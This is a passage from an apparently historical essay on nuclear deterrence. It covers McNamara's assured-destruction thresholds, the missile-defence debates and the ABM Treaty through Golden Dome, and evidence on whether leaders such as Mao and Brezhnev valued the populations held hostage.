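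The thresholds seem to have followed how Soviet population and industry were spread among cities rather than any study of what Soviet leaders valued. The 1964 memorandum cites no evidence about those leaders where it sets its threshold. The threshold does match the distribution of Soviet cities. The 150 largest held 27 per cent of the population and 69 per cent of industry, and the memorandum compares the cost of different weapons by how many of each would be needed to attack about 150 cities. Enthoven and Smith called the standard a "judgment" that McNamara reached and the president and Congress accepted.

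The industrial figure also depended on how the Pentagon measured industry. The estimates of industrial damage in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) fell because analysts had stopped giving extra weight to war industries, which were concentrated in a few places. McNamara (1967) said in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* that 400 warheads would be enough to destroy half of Soviet industry, whereas in Enthoven and Smith's figures 200 destroy 72 per cent. The required share fell from two-thirds to a half over the same years, although nobody claimed that Soviet leaders had come to value their industry more.

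McNamara wanted a numerical standard for assured destruction partly so that he could refuse new weapons. The Air Force was asking for between 2,400 and 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McGeorge Bundy, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, later wrote that McNamara settled on 1,000 because Congress would accept that number as large enough, and that he could not have shown it was strategically necessary. The abstract of *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966* describes the strategy as a way to reconcile nuclear superiority with the cost of Johnson's social programmes. By the 1964 estimates, the missiles already authorized could kill 105 million people after a Soviet first strike, nearly twice the standard.

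A flattening curve shows where extra warheads stop adding much damage, but not how much damage is enough to deter. That depends on w, the weight a leader gives to his people's deaths. With the earlier values of 100 for the prize and 20 for other losses, and a nine-in-ten chance of retaliation, a threat to kill 55 million people deters any leader whose w is above about 1.7. A threat to kill 118 million lowers that threshold to about 0.8. The extra 63 million deaths therefore make a difference only if the Soviet leader's w is between those two values, and McNamara assumed that it was not.

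The standard was a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy, not a doctrine for using them. McNamara's staff distinguished between the two, according to an article by Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht that Muskie put into the Congressional Record in *Counterforce Strategy* (1974). The rule did not require a president to answer every nuclear attack by destroying cities. But because officials kept talking about assured destruction, other possible wars got less serious thought.

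### When protecting people looks like preparing to attack

If deterrence depends on each side being able to kill the other's people, a government that protects its own people weakens the other side's deterrent. Critics found this shocking, because most people think defending the population is a government's first duty.

Fallout shelters were the simplest protection. The 1964 memorandum estimates that 400 warheads would kill 68 million people in the Soviet Union, or 51 million if it had a nationwide shelter programme. The United States would then have to deliver about 700 warheads to threaten 68 million people. The memorandum also estimates that American shelters costing $5.2 billion would cut American deaths in a full Soviet attack from 163 million to 120 million. McNamara supported shelters at home, but he also said that each country's problem of limiting damage was the other's problem of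 assured destruction.

Protection helps an attacker more than a victim. Suppose a country has a shield that can stop 100 warheads. If its enemy attacks first with 1,000 warheads, 900 get through, and the shield has hardly helped. But if the country strikes first and destroys 900 of them on the ground, the shield can stop the 100 that are left. The enemy therefore sees the shield as useful mainly for escaping its retaliation.

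The memorandum shows how hard it is to separate the two uses. It considers spending $10 billion on shelters, air defences and extra missiles for destroying Soviet weapons. With this package, 118 million Americans would die if the Soviets attacked cities and military targets simultaneously, hardly fewer than with shelters alone. If the Soviets delayed attacking cities, 82 million would die, because American missiles could first destroy some of the weapons being withheld. The package thus worked best against an enemy who was trying to spare American cities, and would have punished him for the restraint McNamara had asked for in 1962.

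Shelters alone are ambiguous evidence of a government's plans, as Schelling acknowledged in his footnote. In the 1970s, American critics of arms control cited Soviet civil defence as a sign that the country's leaders did not accept being held hostage. Yet a U.S. congressional hearing on civil preparedness in the same decade opened with the argument that a country that could not defend its people was unlikely to survive for long. Soviet officials could have made the same argument without planning to attack anyone.

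### The missile defence debate of 1966 to 1969

By 1966 the Soviet Union was building an *anti-ballistic missile* system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy an American one, Nike-X, with local defences for 25 cities. Nike-X would use long-range interceptors above the atmosphere and fast short-range ones for warheads that got past them.

McNamara made the most detailed case against it in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written late that year. He compared a lighter defence covering 25 cities with a heavier one covering 50, before and after the Soviets responded by building more missiles. The figures are projected American deaths in 1976, in millions.

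| American defence | Soviets strike first, no new missiles | Soviets strike first, after building more | Americans strike first, no new Soviet missiles | Americans strike first, after Soviets build more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 cities ($9.9 billion) | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| 50 cities ($19.4 billion) | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

McNamara thought the Soviets would look mainly at what would happen if the Americans struck first. With the heavier defence, an American president could start a nuclear war and expect to lose five million people instead of eighty million. McNamara called it "a most unrealistic assumption" that the Soviets would do nothing in response. He expected them to build enough missiles to put American lives at risk again, so both countries would spend a great deal and end up nearly where they started.

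The numbers left out deaths from firestorms, disease and social collapse, and McNamara warned that small changes in the attack would alter them greatly. He also assumed that both countries' defences would work well, although the Americans had not yet flown their long-range interceptor. The Army's earlier system, Nike-Zeus, would have cost $13 billion to $14 billion, and he thought most of it would have needed replacing almost as soon as it was ready.

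Whether the Soviets could cheaply offset an American shield depended on how many Americans they thought they had to threaten. If 22 million was enough, they would spend $1 for every $4 the United States spent on defence. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would spend about $1.67 for each American dollar. If they had adopted McNamara's own standard of 20 to 25 per cent of the population, or roughly 42 to 53 million Americans, offsetting the shield would have cost them about as much as it cost the United States, or a little more. Cost alone was therefore not a clear argument against the shield. McNamara's stronger argument was about motive. He thought the Soviet government would pay whatever it took to keep its deterrent, just as he would.

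The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), an internal digest of Robert McNamara's statements, says that annual spending on strategic defences had fallen from $2.2 billion to $1.4 billion since 1962, and calls this unwarranted given the growing Soviet threat. It also records that McNamara, like Schelling in 1960, saw some advantage for the United States in better-protected Soviet missiles.

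The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, said in London in February 1967 that missile defence saved lives and did not cause the arms race. McNamara could not persuade him otherwise when they met that June. For several years the American government therefore had to argue that Soviet leaders should leave their own people undefended against missiles.

On 18 September 1967 McNamara made the argument in public. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records him warning of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon," in which the Soviets would respond to a heavy American shield by adding enough offensive weapons to cancel it. In the same speech, however, he announced a light defence against China. In his 1966 memorandum he had estimated that 25 Chinese missiles could kill five million Americans without a defence, but none if there was one. Against 75 missiles, a defence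 would reduce the deaths from ten million to one million. He accepted that Americans would remain hostages to the Soviet Union because he saw no way to prevent it, but he thought they could still avoid becoming hostages to China.

Residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having the light system's nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes. In 1969 President Nixon moved the planned sites away from cities and gave the system a new main task, protecting American missiles. Under the hostage argument this was a large change, because defending cities reduces the risk to a country's own people, while defending missiles keeps the enemy's people at risk. A Senate amendment to stop the deployment failed that August on a tied vote.

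The debate also left the United States with a new offensive weapon, the missile with several warheads. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who advised the government, describes its origin in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. American engineers designed decoys to get past the Moscow defences. Light decoys slow down in the atmosphere, which distinguishes them from warheads, so the engineers made them heavier and more like real warheads, until it made sense to put a bomb in each one. The Moscow system never grew beyond 64 interceptors, but by then the armed forces had found that the new missiles were also good for attacking military targets, and they kept them. As McNamara had predicted, the Soviet defence had led the United States to add offensive weapons. Missiles with several warheads also put missiles in their silos at risk. In his 1966 memorandum, McNamara had already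 warned that the Soviets could destroy large numbers of American missiles if they put six accurate warheads on each of their largest ones.

### The treaty of 1972

The two governments settled the question with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which they signed in Moscow in May 1972. Each promised not to build a defence of its whole territory. The treaty at first allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, but a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site with at most 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut the site down within months of completing it.

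The treaty also banned mobile interceptors, space-based interceptors, and launchers that could reload quickly, so that neither side could expand a legal system before the other could respond. It was the closest thing to a written contract for Schelling's exchange of hostages, because each government agreed to leave its people exposed to the other's missiles. Greenwood and Nacht report that critics called it a "codification of the immoral relationship" in which the two superpowers held each other's populations hostage. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute had already named the relationship "mutual assured destruction" to mock it with the initials MAD.

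It is less clear whether both sides accepted the bargain in the same spirit. *SALT Implications of BMD Options*, an American paper from about 1980, estimates that the United States put twice as much effort into developing missile defences as the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and that by 1980 the Soviets may have been ahead by five to one. The estimate is rough, because the analysts calculated what Soviet programmes would have cost in the United States. The treaty allowed research, and the Soviet Union deployed fewer than the 100 launchers it was permitted. A government that continues such research may be planning to abandon the bargain or protecting itself in case the other side does, and an observer cannot tell which from its spending alone.

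### Could anyone have chosen otherwise?

In 1973, the year he became director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the strategist Fred Iklé opened the argument over this question with *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last Out the Century?* He wrote that American policy rested on a method of warfare "universally condemned since the Dark Ages—the mass killing of hostages." He also thought it imprudent to rely on every future leader of both countries staying rational and in control of his weapons. Greenwood and Nacht summarize him as wanting alternatives to a doctrine and weaponry that called for massive, instantaneous retaliation against civilians.

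Panofsky replied in the same journal, *Foreign Affairs*, with *The Mutual-Hostage Relationship Between America and Russia*. He said that Iklé had exaggerated how rigid the plans were and that a president had options other than an immediate massive attack. More fundamentally, he argued that neither new technology nor new strategy could end the mutual-hostage relationship. In the WGBH interview, he says that a defence would provoke the other side to add warheads and decoys, probably for less than the defence cost, and would leave the country that built it "just as vulnerable as they were before."

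Panofsky and Spurgeon Keeny, a former arms control official, returned to the question in the winter of 1981–82 with *MAD versus NUTS*. NUTS stood for "nuclear utilization target selection," their label for plans to fight a limited nuclear war against chosen targets. They argued that such plans could not free either population from being held hostage, because attacks on military targets would still kill many civilians, nobody could count on controlling escalation, and enough weapons would survive to destroy the cities later. They therefore saw mutual assured destruction as a condition the two countries were in, whatever doctrine they announced.

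The table of Soviet losses supports Panofsky on the narrow question. A country that could deliver 1,600 warheads in 1964 could lose 1,500 of them and still kill 25 million people. To end the hostage relationship, a government would need a nearly perfect defense, a nearly perfect first strike or disarmament far beyond anything the two sides had discussed.

But governments could still choose how fast their forces had to fire, which targets they aimed at and whether they tried to make the other side's weapons vulnerable. Iklé's worry about accidents concerned those choices, and Panofsky's physics does not resolve it. The fact that two populations are vulnerable also does not show that their vulnerability has kept the peace.

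### Reagan's shield

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space. Reagan disliked relying on a threat to avenge Americans after they were dead and wanted to be able to save them. In the same speech he admitted that others could see a shield combined with offensive weapons as part of an aggressive policy.

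The Soviet Union had about 10,000 long-range warheads in the mid-1980s. A shield that stopped 99 per cent of them would still have let 100 through. In 1964 the Pentagon estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 25 million people in the Soviet Union, and that 100 ten-megaton warheads would kill 88 million in the United States, where more people lived in large cities. Most Soviet warheads of the 1980s were smaller, but 100 of them would still have caused the worst disaster in American history.

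In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set a test for any missile defence system. It had to survive an attack on itself, and adding to it had to cost less than the weapons the enemy would need to overcome the addition. The second condition repeated McNamara's comparison of costs. No design passed the test. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed eliminating all their long-range ballistic missiles or even all nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining the programme to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan offered to share the technology, which in principle would have removed the advantage a shield gives an attacker, but Gorbachev did not believe him.

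### After the treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. He said the treaty prevented Americans from defending themselves against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. The system his government built eventually had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, enough to oppose a small North Korean attack but not a Russian one.

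The results only partly fit the action-reaction argument. Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, and the number of Russian long-range warheads kept falling for years. Russia did abandon START II, an earlier agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons designed to get around missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and said they were a response to the withdrawal. Governments often give such explanations for weapons they wanted anyway. But these weapons were expensive ways to reach targets that ordinary missiles could already reach, so it is plausible that Russia had some real fear of a future shield.

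President Donald Trump went much further than Bush. His executive order of 27 January 2025 called for a shield against attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries," whereas earlier governments had said they would rely on deterrence against Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome. That May, Trump put its cost at $175 billion, promised it would be working within about three years, and said it would finish the job Reagan had started.

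Much of the cost comes from interceptors in space. Because they circle the Earth, only a few are within reach of any launch site at a given moment. To stop twice as many missiles fired at once from the same place, the defender needs roughly twice as many interceptors in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that a set of space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years.

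The executive order also required the armed forces to guarantee America's ability to retaliate. The United States would therefore keep other countries' people at risk while trying to protect its own. Russia and China objected to this combination in a joint statement of 8 May 2025, which called the project deeply destabilizing and accused Washington of denying the link between offensive and defensive weapons. China's foreign ministry later urged the United States to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, saying that the shield was a matter for the Americans but would make talks on strategic stability necessary.

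Limits on offensive weapons were expiring at the same time. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did too, and warned that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted experts to negotiate a better one.

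The old limit was nearly four times the 400 warheads that McNamara had considered a completely adequate deterrent, although many of today's warheads are less powerful than those he had in mind. By his standard, neither country needs more weapons to hold the other's people hostage. But a government that expects the other side to build a large missile defense still has a reason to want more, and without a treaty it has less reliable information about how many warheads the other side has.

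### China

The United States has never formally accepted mutual vulnerability with China. In 2009 a Council on Foreign Relations task force, led by former defense secretary William Perry and former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, argued that this vulnerability was a fact to be managed, not a choice. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment made a fuller case in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability* (2022). Supporters hope that acknowledging the vulnerability would give Beijing less reason to build more weapons and make it more willing to discuss limits.

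Opponents think that if Washington admitted it could not prevent China from destroying American cities, leaders in Tokyo might doubt that an American president would risk those cities for Japan, and leaders in Beijing might feel freer to use conventional force against Taiwan. Schelling had faced the same problem with America's allies in Western Europe. But it is unclear how much a public admission would change, because Japanese and Chinese officials can count missiles for themselves, and an American president in a crisis would have to consider the danger to American cities whether or not an earlier government had admitted it.

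China would probably want more than a promise to accept vulnerability, which would mean little while the United States was building a missile defence meant to end it. Missile defence also threatens a small nuclear force more than a large one. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. Chinese leaders have not explained their plans. They may be responding partly to American missile defence, and they may also want more freedom to act in a war over Taiwan. The situation McNamara planned for in 1966, when a light defence might have stopped every Chinese missile, no longer exists.

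## 1957 to the present: whether leaders value the people held hostage

Every estimate of how many Soviet or Chinese deaths would be enough to deter rests on the assumption that someone in Moscow or Beijing would care about those deaths. Schelling's exchange of hostages requires more specifically that the person who decides on war lose something he cares about when his people die. Other people's grief matters only if it affects him. When William Marshal was held hostage, his father decided what happened to the castle, however badly his mother may have wanted her son back.

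### Four reasons a leader might mind

A leader may care about his people, as most fathers care about a son. He may depend on them, because they grow the food, build the weapons and fill the army that make him powerful. He may fear that the survivors, or his own generals, will remove him for causing a disaster. He may also live among them, so bombs that killed them would probably kill him and his family too.

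In the deterrence condition, s × (w × H + L) > G, the weight w can represent concern alone, and L, the leader's other losses, can include the other three reasons. With the earlier prize of 100 points and an even chance of retaliation, a leader whose w is zero holds back only if those other losses exceed 200 points, ten times the 20 used in the earlier examples.

The table breaks down the losses of four imaginary rulers by reason, again using invented values. Each ruler faces the deaths of 50 million people, and the first counts every million deaths as a loss of 5 points.

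| Ruler | Concern | Army and industry | Office | His own life | Expected loss at even odds | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about his people but risks nothing else | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 125 | Yes |
| Indifferent to them but fully exposed | 0 | 90 | 80 | 150 | 160 | Yes |
| Indifferent, with a safe bunker | 0 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 85 | No |
| Indifferent, with a bunker and a loyal police force | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 45 | No |

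A ruler who has no feeling for his people may still fear for his life, his power and his industry. A nuclear threat can therefore restrain him more than it restrains a ruler who cares about his people. But he can reduce these fears by digging a bunker, strengthening his police and moving his factories. An enemy who relied on those fears would then have a weaker deterrent, even without losing any missiles. The same measures would not remove a ruler's concern for his people.

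### From subjects to nations

Schelling's history suggests that European rulers once had much less reason to mind harm to their subjects. *The Diplomacy of Violence* describes three stages in how war has involved civilians in Western Europe. In the first, from about 1648 to Napoleon, monarchs fought over bits of territory with mostly mercenary troops. A farmer in Bohemia worried more about soldiers near his crops and daughters than about whether the King of Prussia or the Emperor of Austria ruled him, and neither ruler needed his enthusiasm. Burning his village would have coerced nobody, and it would have spoiled the land both rulers wanted. Schelling adds that opposing sovereigns had much more in common with each other than with their own subjects. A king who bypassed his rival and attacked the rival's people might have encouraged revolution in both countries.

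In the second stage, Napoleon's France mobilized a whole nation. People fought, made weapons and grew food for a war they regarded as their own. Because they might influence whether it went on, hurting them now had a purpose. General William Sherman, who led a Union army through Georgia in the American Civil War, assumed that Southerners could end the war when he wrote that if they wanted peace, "they and their relatives must stop the war."

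Nuclear weapons brought the third stage, in which a government can do this kind of harm on a huge scale before it has beaten the enemy's army. They did not make the opposing ruler care more about the people an attacker can now reach, and they may have weakened one reason he had to care. Napoleon needed huge numbers of willing soldiers, whereas Schelling points out that a small number of trained pilots can now carry enough energy to burn tens of millions of people. A leader who expects a war to last one afternoon will still need his people's labour afterwards, but he needs their enthusiasm about as little as the King of Prussia did.

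Even a leader who depends on his people and cares about them may be hard to coerce if the threatened harm is too small. Schelling made this point when he remarked that a few casualties would not have swayed Churchill. German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians in the Blitz of 1940 and 1941. If staying in the war was worth 100 points to Churchill and he counted each million deaths as a loss of 2,300 points, the Blitz deaths would have been a loss of about 99 points, and he could still have fought on.

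Hitler was a different case at the end of the war. On 19 March 1945 he ordered his forces to destroy Germany's own transport, factories and supplies before the Allies could use them. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, later said Hitler had told him there was no need to consider what the German people would require to survive. Speer wanted to be remembered as the man who resisted the order, so his account deserves some caution, but the order itself is well documented. By then Hitler was about to lose his country, his office and his life whatever he did, and a threat to kill more Germans would have given him no reason to stop.

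### Mao and half of mankind

People who doubt that every leader would mind losing the hostages usually cite Mao Zedong. On 18 November 1957 he spoke without a script to a conference of communist parties in Moscow. *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957) records his estimate that a future war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, a figure he thought too low if atomic bombs fell. He said it "would not be that bad even if it were a half." He expected that the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world socialist, and the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years. He had argued the point with Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, whom he found more pessimistic.

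The remark sounds less reckless in context. Mao told the delegates that one must always allow for the worst case, and he called the prospect very scary. He was talking about a war that the imperialists might impose on the communist countries, not one he proposed to start. Shortly before, he had said they should use every means to secure fifteen years of peace. The record is an English translation of a Russian version of his Chinese speech, and Mao later edited the Chinese text. In the edited version, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957), he declares near the start that socialism is already overwhelmingly stronger, while in the unedited record he first asks which side will defeat the other.

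Mao's audience was alarmed all the same. In *Mao, Khrushchev, and the Moscow Conference, 1957*, the historian Shen (2020) calls the comments on nuclear war "outrageous" and says that Mao's improvised remarks shocked the Kremlin. In *The Bomb is Back*, a review of books on China's nuclear programme, Zhao (2026) largely takes Mao at his word, as willing to contemplate losing half the world's population for the total victory of socialism. Zhao thinks this recklessness led Khrushchev to end Soviet help with the Chinese bomb in 1959.

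Others stress China's weakness at the time. Arms Control Wonk's *Mao on the Bomb* (2014) presents Mao's dismissal of nuclear weapons as the answer of a leader who faced nuclear threats, had no bomb and could not match his enemies in planes, tanks or ships. Zhao partly agrees, and notes that Stalin made a similar claim during the American nuclear monopoly, when he said that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves. Like William Marshal's father, Mao had good reason to say he did not care, whether or not it was true.

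The day after China's first nuclear test, UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) reported that Mao had supposedly asked a Yugoslav visitor in 1957 what it would matter if atomic bombs killed 300 million Chinese, since many people would be left. The story is hard to assess because the report gives no source for the conversation and says Mao had never made such a remark in public.

Even if Mao meant every word of his Moscow speech, it doesn't show how much weight he gave to the deaths he described. Half of mankind was then about 1,350 million people. A leader who counts each million deaths as a loss of 2 points would accept that many for a prize worth more than 2,700 points, and the prize Mao described was a socialist world. A leader who gives the deaths no weight would accept them for any prize. Either leader could have given the speech, but the first would be harder to tempt into a war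 over a minor island.

Mao's conduct is better evidence. After Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on the border in 1969, he worried about a Soviet nuclear strike. Zhao reports that Mao led the drafting of a directive telling the army to prepare for an early, large-scale and nuclear war. That October, senior leaders left Beijing for other cities, and the Chinese government opened border talks with Moscow. Mao was evidently not indifferent to a nuclear attack, but the departure from Beijing may mean he was thinking mainly of himself and his government.

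The famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth, is strong evidence that he had no great concern for his people. Zhao puts the deaths at 30 million or more between 1958 and 1962, and says that lavish spending on nuclear weapons continued throughout. Mao could have changed the policies that were starving people, but he was slow to do so. The famine did weaken him politically. In 1962 he had to criticize himself in front of thousands of officials, and for a time colleagues took over much of economic policy. A leader who cares little about his people's deaths may still have to fear how other politicians will react to them.

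### Brezhnev at the button

Evidence about Soviet leaders comes mainly from interviews that an American contractor, the BDM Corporation, carried out for the Pentagon as the Cold War ended. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull published the records in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. The most useful witness was General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its secret manual on strategy.

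Danilevich described a 1972 exercise, the last of three in which the General Staff worked out the effects of a US first strike. Officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the premier, that 80 million Soviet citizens would die, about a third of the population. The country would lose 85 per cent of its industrial capacity and nearly all its armed forces, and lethal radiation would cover its European part. By Danilevich's account, both men were "visibly terrified."

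The exercise also included launches of three missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had to press the button. He turned pale and his hand shook. He asked Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, several times to assure him that nothing would happen in the real world. Danilevich was standing next to Grechko. In an earlier interview, in 1990, Danilevich said that Brezhnev became agitated at the thought of nuclear weapons and trembled when an exercise required him to decide on their use.

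Both accounts come from Danilevich, about two decades after the event. The 1990 record rests on an interviewer's notes and the 1992 one on a tape. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines's doctoral thesis (1995), also draws on interviews with former Soviet officials, so it is not a wholly independent check. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that time and selective memory can distort such testimony. They also report that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with it. But Danilevich had no obvious reason to invent the shaking hand, and the story does not flatter the government he served.

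If the recollection is accurate, Brezhnev minded a great deal, but his reaction does not show whether he feared for his people, his industry, his army or his own life. The briefing predicted the loss of the first three together, and he could easily have imagined his own death. His reaction also does not show how much damage it took to disturb him. The forecast of 80 million deaths was well above the 55 million that McNamara had taken as his standard in 1964, and nobody reported how Brezhnev would have reacted to a forecast of 5 million.

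Danilevich, who had written the summary of the study, said that it never appeared because officials thought it would harm morale and resolve. Analysts then added factors to their models that lowered the predicted damage, for example by assuming that some warheads would miss or fail to explode, and nuclear war came to look more tolerable on paper than it had in 1972.

A leader can weigh only the deaths he expects. With the usual values of 100 for the prize and 20 for other losses, and an even chance of retaliation, a forecast of 80 million deaths deters anyone whose w is above 2.25. If his staff cut the forecast to 20 million, it deters only those whose w is above 9, even though the enemy's missiles and the leader's feelings have not changed.

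Fidel Castro's change of mind shows how much this kind of information can matter. Zhao writes that during the 1962 missile crisis, Cuba's leaders seem to have been willing to risk their country's total destruction for world revolution. According to Danilevich, Castro again pressed Moscow for a harder line in the early 1980s, including possible nuclear strikes on the United States. He changed his position considerably after the General Staff explained what fallout and other environmental effects of such strikes would do to Cuba. He may have cared more about Cubans than his speeches suggested, or he may have been less willing to lose them to Soviet weapons than to American ones.

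Brezhnev's fear also did little to limit the number of Soviet weapons. Danilevich said that Brezhnev avoided military questions and let the defence ministry decide what forces it needed. When the Soviet Union resumed its build-up in the mid-1970s, planners took no account of what would happen if anyone used the weapons. Brezhnev would still have had to approve a nuclear war, so his fear could have restrained that decision.

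### One city or a third of the country

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought that leaders minded losing their people far more than the planners supposed. In *To Cap the Volcano*, a 1969 *Foreign Affairs* article, he wrote that analysts in research institutes could set "acceptable" damage at tens of millions of lives, but that among real political leaders in Washington or Moscow, a decision that would bring a single hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities "would be recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder."

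Bundy's claim and McNamara's standard imply leaders who value their people very differently. Suppose one bomb on a city kills 2 million people and the other values stay the same. At even odds, the threat of losing one city deters only leaders whose w is above 90, while the threat of losing 55 million people deters any leader whose w is above about 3.3. If Bundy was right, both superpowers had many times more weapons than they needed to deter each other.

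He had good evidence about American presidents. He had sat with Kennedy through the Cuban crisis, and in 1961 the government had rejected Kaysen's plan for a first strike, which would have put New York and Chicago at risk. His view of Soviet leaders rested mostly on analogy. Brezhnev's trembling hand fits that view, but it would also fit a leader who valued his people much less, since the briefing concerned the loss of a third of the country.

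Governments have also accepted the loss of cities when the alternative seemed worse. The Soviet government did not surrender Leningrad during a German siege that killed at least 600,000 of the city's inhabitants. Bundy was writing about leaders who could choose not to start or widen a war. His sentence is little help in predicting what a leader would do if he believed he would lose his country either way.

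### The case that Soviet leaders put other things first

The historian Richard Pipes used this record of suffering to attack American policy. In his 1977 *Commentary* article "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War," he argued that a country that had lost perhaps 60 million people since 1914 to two world wars, a civil war, famines and purges must have its own idea of unacceptable damage. As Burr and Savranskaya quote him, he believed Soviet planners thought a country with better preparation and strategy "could win and emerge a viable society."

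Pipes's figure combines very different kinds of death. Soviet citizens killed fighting the German invasion died in a war their government had not chosen, against an enemy who meant to enslave or kill much of the population. Their deaths show what the country could endure in order to survive, but they don't show how many lives its leaders would sacrifice for a piece of West Germany. A leader who had lived through such losses could also be more afraid of repeating them. The purges and the famine of the early 1930s support Pipes's argument better, because Stalin's own policies caused them. But Stalin chose most victims of the purges himself, partly to make his power safer, whereas a nuclear attack on Moscow would have killed the people who kept him in power.

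The interviews only partly refute him. Burr and Savranskaya report that a Defence Ministry study of 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, and that no one in the leadership believed the official doctrine that the country could survive one. Kosygin was so opposed to striking first on warning of an attack that he forbade discussing it. Danilevich, however, said that he and his colleagues thought they could win by hitting the Americans first and then using their general superiority, and that until the beginning of the 1980s they believed the country could survive. He also thought that Khrushchev might well have used nuclear weapons if a crisis had gone far enough.

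Soviet leaders may therefore have dreaded nuclear war while some of their generals still planned to win it. Pipes had studied the writings of Soviet officers, which were reasonable evidence of the officers' views but weaker evidence of the views of the politicians who would have had to give the order. The officers had tried to reduce those politicians' fear by changing the forecasts.

Another doubt concerned the leaders' own safety. The CIA estimated in 1978 that the Soviet Union had enough blast-proof shelter for about 110,000 officials, nearly all its leaders at every level. A government may protect its officials much better than its people simply to keep functioning in a war, as the American government did when it built its own bunkers. But such shelters still weaken the fourth reason for minding. In the table, adding a bunker is enough to make the threat fail to deter a ruler it would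 otherwise deter.

### Threatening the leaders themselves

American governments responded by threatening more than people and factories. National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which President Nixon signed on 17 January 1974, ordered plans for limited nuclear strikes. According to Amadae, the planners stopped counting "population per se" as a target and aimed at whatever the Soviet Union would need to recover after a war. They would spare the centres of Soviet political leadership at first, so that the United States could keep threatening them during the war. The official wording described holding some vital targets "hostage to subsequent destruction." The plans deliberately made hostages of Soviet leaders, who had already been at risk because they lived in Moscow.

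President Carter went further with Presidential Directive 59, which he signed in July 1980. It prepared American forces for a nuclear war that might last weeks or months. Harold Brown, his defence secretary, explained that the United States had to threaten what he thought Soviet leaders valued most, namely their political and military control, their armed forces and the industry that could sustain a war. That summer the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued in *Foreign Policy* that the Soviet state could recover from enormous losses of life and industry as long as its essential assets survived. They wanted the United States to be able to destroy the Soviet state itself.

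Officials also hoped that the new threats would be more believable. Amadae writes that nobody could imagine Carter, with his strong moral scruples, ordering the massive retaliation that assured destruction required. A president unwilling to destroy Leningrad might still order an attack on a command bunker. In the deterrence condition, a more believable threat raises s, the chance of retaliation, which would help deter a leader whether or not he valued his people.

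Critics answered that the bunkers, ministries and factories were in or near the cities. In their pastoral letter of 1983, the American Catholic bishops reported that the war plan listed 60 military targets in Moscow. Amadae points out that any attack meant to prevent Soviet recovery would have killed enormous numbers of civilians, because people live near industry. She also cites documents from late in Carter's presidency confirming that civilian populations remained targets. Most of the hostages were therefore still under threat after the change of doctrine. The new doctrine increased the threat to a Soviet leader who cared only about himself, but left it nearly the same for one who cared about his people.

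Because the threats overlapped, the American government could threaten everything that a Soviet leader might plausibly value without settling the argument between Bundy and Pipes. But threatening his life and control had a drawback that threatening his people did not, since weapons that can destroy a leader's bunker in retaliation can also destroy it in a surprise attack. The indifferent but exposed ruler in the table would lose 320 points in all if the enemy struck. If he feels safe as long as he keeps the peace, even odds of retaliation give him an expected loss of 160, and he holds back from a prize of 100. If he sees a one-in-five chance that the enemy will try to kill him anyway, attacking adds only (0.5 − 0.2) × 320, or 96 points, to his expected losses, so he attacks because the prize is larger.

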